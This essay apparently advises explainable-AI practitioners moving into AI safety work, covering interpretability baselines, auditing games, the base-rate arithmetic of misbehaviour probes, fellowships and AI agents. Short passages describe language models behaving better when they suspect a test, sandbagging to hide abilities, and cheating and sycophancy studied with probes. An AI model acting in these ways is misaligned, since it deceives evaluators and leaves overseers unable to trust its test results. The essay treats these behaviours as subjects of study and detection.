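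Even a random network produces similar activations each time it processes the word "Paris", so an autoencoder can find a clear "Paris" feature although the network has learned nothing about Paris. Suppose 80% of the features from a trained model look interpretable, but so do 75% of those from a random one. The 80% is then little evidence of what the model learned in training, even though it would be impressive on its own. Researchers who have seen saliency maps fail this kind of test have good reason to ask for the comparison with a random network before they trust a figure like the 80%.

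User studies and auditing games have similar designs, though they share less history. The apartment experiments and the auditing games both gave extra help to only some participants, then tested who found a known fault. Both kinds of study need random assignment, a known right answer, a fair comparison group and instructions that don't give the answer away.

Someone trained in user studies might also question how auditing games count participants. Human audits are slow, so researchers increasingly run one AI auditor many times, as in AuditBench. Repeated runs help measure that auditor's reliability, but they aren't equivalent to the same number of different people, because every run may miss the same things.

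Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers think the broader habit of ruling out other explanations also transfers. They see little difference between planning an experiment on activations and choosing a small change to a prompt, since both require that habit. The researchers are assessing their own abilities, however. They had also already studied language models, so their view is weaker evidence about someone whose experience is with credit scores.

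### What a newcomer has to learn

A credit model may take twenty inputs and produce one score, while a language model produces new activations at every layer for every token. A researcher has to know what each part of the network does with these activations, or she may apply a familiar method where its assumptions fail. For example, the normalisation step makes ordinary gradients misleading.

The engineering can be harder to learn than the mathematics. Anthropic's examples of an interpretability engineer's projects include a pipeline that collects petabytes of activations and shuffles them. It is easy to reach that scale. Consider a model with 80 layers and 8,192 activations per layer, each taking up two bytes. Saving the activations for a billion tokens requires

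80 × 8,192 × 2 × 1,000,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.3 petabytes,

or more than a thousand one-terabyte drives. Researchers shuffle the data because neighbouring tokens in a text are similar, and a sparse autoencoder learns better from a varied mixture. The models themselves are also large. AISI counts experience with models of around 100 billion parameters or more as useful for its engineers, and at two bytes per parameter such a model takes up 200 gigabytes before it has read anything. Researchers often have to split it across several chips.

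A person moving from explainable AI also has to stop assuming that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. A language model can behave better when it suspects a test. It may also deliberately do badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI's model-transparency team has run auditing games for sandbagging and looked for open models that game tests of their behaviour.

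### Why a good probe can raise mostly false alarms

Experienced responsible-AI data scientists may already be skilled at working with rare events, such as fraud, loan default and serious illness. People who build models to detect these events learn that a detector can look excellent in testing and still be wrong most times it raises an alarm.

Suppose a probe catches 95% of transcripts in which a model misbehaves and wrongly flags 1% of the others. A safety team runs it on 10,000 transcripts, of which 10 are bad. On average, the results would be:

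| Transcripts | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Good | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |
| All | 109.4 | 9,890.6 | 10,000 |

The probe raises about 109.4 flags, of which about 9.5 are correct, so its precision, or share of correct flags, is about 9%.

Researchers often test probes on equal numbers of good and bad examples. With 100 of each, this probe would catch 95 bad transcripts and wrongly flag one good one, for an accuracy of 97% and a precision of 99%. The two tests differ only in the share of transcripts that are bad, which is half in this one and a thousandth in the other.

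Accuracy on realistic data can be just as misleading. The probe classifies 99.0% of the 10,000 transcripts correctly, but a program that never flags anything would classify 99.9% correctly.

The probe is still useful. A team that reads 109 transcripts instead of 10,000 avoids almost all of the work and still finds nearly every bad one. But it should not punish or retrain a model based on a single flag. To make half the flags correct while catching the same number of bad transcripts, the team would need to reduce the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.1%.

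It would also need far more test data to know whether it had succeeded. If a probe raises no false alarms on 200 good transcripts, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. (A common rule of thumb divides 3 by the number of clean results to get an upper limit with 95% confidence.) At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 150 of the 9,990 good transcripts. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 good transcripts with no false alarms, and they have to resemble the ones the probe will be used on.

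Anthropic has advertised for an engineer to work on closely related questions, including how to make safety tests reflect real use and how to know that the systems grading them are accurate. Someone who has monitored a fraud model would have relevant experience, even without ever having trained a probe.

### Fellowships, open tools and one career

Safety employers often want evidence that an applicant has already done safety research. AISI's alignment red team requires at least one substantial project in AI safety, security or alignment on frontier language models, even though it also hires junior staff. Someone from another field can get that first project through a fellowship.

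The J++ lens came out of one such programme, the Anthropic Fellows Program. Ayonrinde led the project, and Lindsey was his co-author. MATS, another programme, pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers. AISI's model-transparency team lists this kind of training as useful for research scientists but doesn't require it.

People can also start this work without anyone's permission. Ayonrinde and Lindsey released their code, their lenses and a demonstration that runs in a web browser. *jacobian lens* offers ready-made lenses for particular open models, and *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides matched pairs of J-lenses and R-lenses, each fitted on only 25 prompts. A newcomer could use such a pair to repeat part of the R-lens comparison on new examples. The reviewers of Anthropic's global-workspace paper report that they reproduced its main claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open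 model, so outsiders can do useful work of this kind. A careful replication would also give an applicant the public record that AISI asks for.

A fellowship's success rate can overstate how much the fellowship helped, because the organisers choose people who are likely to do well. Suppose a programme admits 50 of 1,000 applicants and 40 of those admitted later get safety jobs, a success rate of 80%. If 35 of the 50 would have found such jobs anyway, the programme increased the number by only 5. A fairer test would compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out, or randomly admit some of the applicants whom the selectors rated equally and compare them with the rest. Either test would measure the fellowship's effect, but not whether a background in explainable AI had helped.

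Thomas Fel's career shows that the move is possible. He worked on explanation methods for image classifiers, and in 2022 co-wrote a study that tested whether explanations helped people predict what a classifier would do. He then spent two years at Harvard's Kempner Institute studying the internal structure of large vision models before joining Goodfire, according to the Harvard Gazette's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*. He told the Gazette that he thinks of a model as "a glass box" because researchers can see all the numbers inside but don't yet know what they mean. At Goodfire he led work on using probes to train models, including the experiments on cheating and sycophancy.

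Fel's methods, models and employers changed, but he kept asking how to explain what a network has learned. He is an unusually successful researcher who spent years studying model internals before he joined a company that works on safety. University magazines are much less likely to profile people who tried the same move and failed.

The evidence that skills transfer between these jobs is thin. The R-lens shows that a method can carry over, but that can happen without its inventors changing jobs. Job advertisements show what employers request, which may differ from what they accept or what the work requires. Rismani and Moon interviewed people about their current jobs and did not follow them into new ones. Wiese and colleagues leave open how far skills in privacy, compliance or risk management carry over even to AI ethics and governance, and they call for studies of people's careers. Such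 a study would need to include explainable-AI researchers who were turned down for safety jobs as well as those who got them.

### When agents do the routine work

AI agents are changing the skills these jobs require. AISI's advertisement for its alignment red team, with a March 2026 deadline, listed skill with AI coding tools as desirable. Its advertisement for the model-transparency team, with a June deadline, required every applicant to be able to build and supervise AI agents while checking the quality of their work. The difference may reflect the two teams' needs rather than a change over three months. Google DeepMind also says researchers have made some interpretability investigations systematic enough for agents to carry out.

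If agents can write the code for a probe or run SHAP on a new model, employers will have less reason to hire someone for knowing how to do so. Knowing which comparison to ask for should become more valuable, because an agent can produce plausible explanations much faster than a person can check them. The random-model test and the base-rate calculation are quick ways to reject bad results.

Engineering still matters. Anthropic wants years of software experience for its interpretability engineers, and AISI's red team wants people who can write complex projects "beyond just research code". Somebody has to notice when an agent's pipeline has mixed up its training and test data, which is hard for someone who has never built a pipeline.

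Agents also write reports that people have to act on, so experiments on how well human auditors use evidence should include agent-written summaries, some of them deliberately wrong. Safety teams may have few people who can run such experiments, since Silva and Oduro found very few safety papers that studied people.
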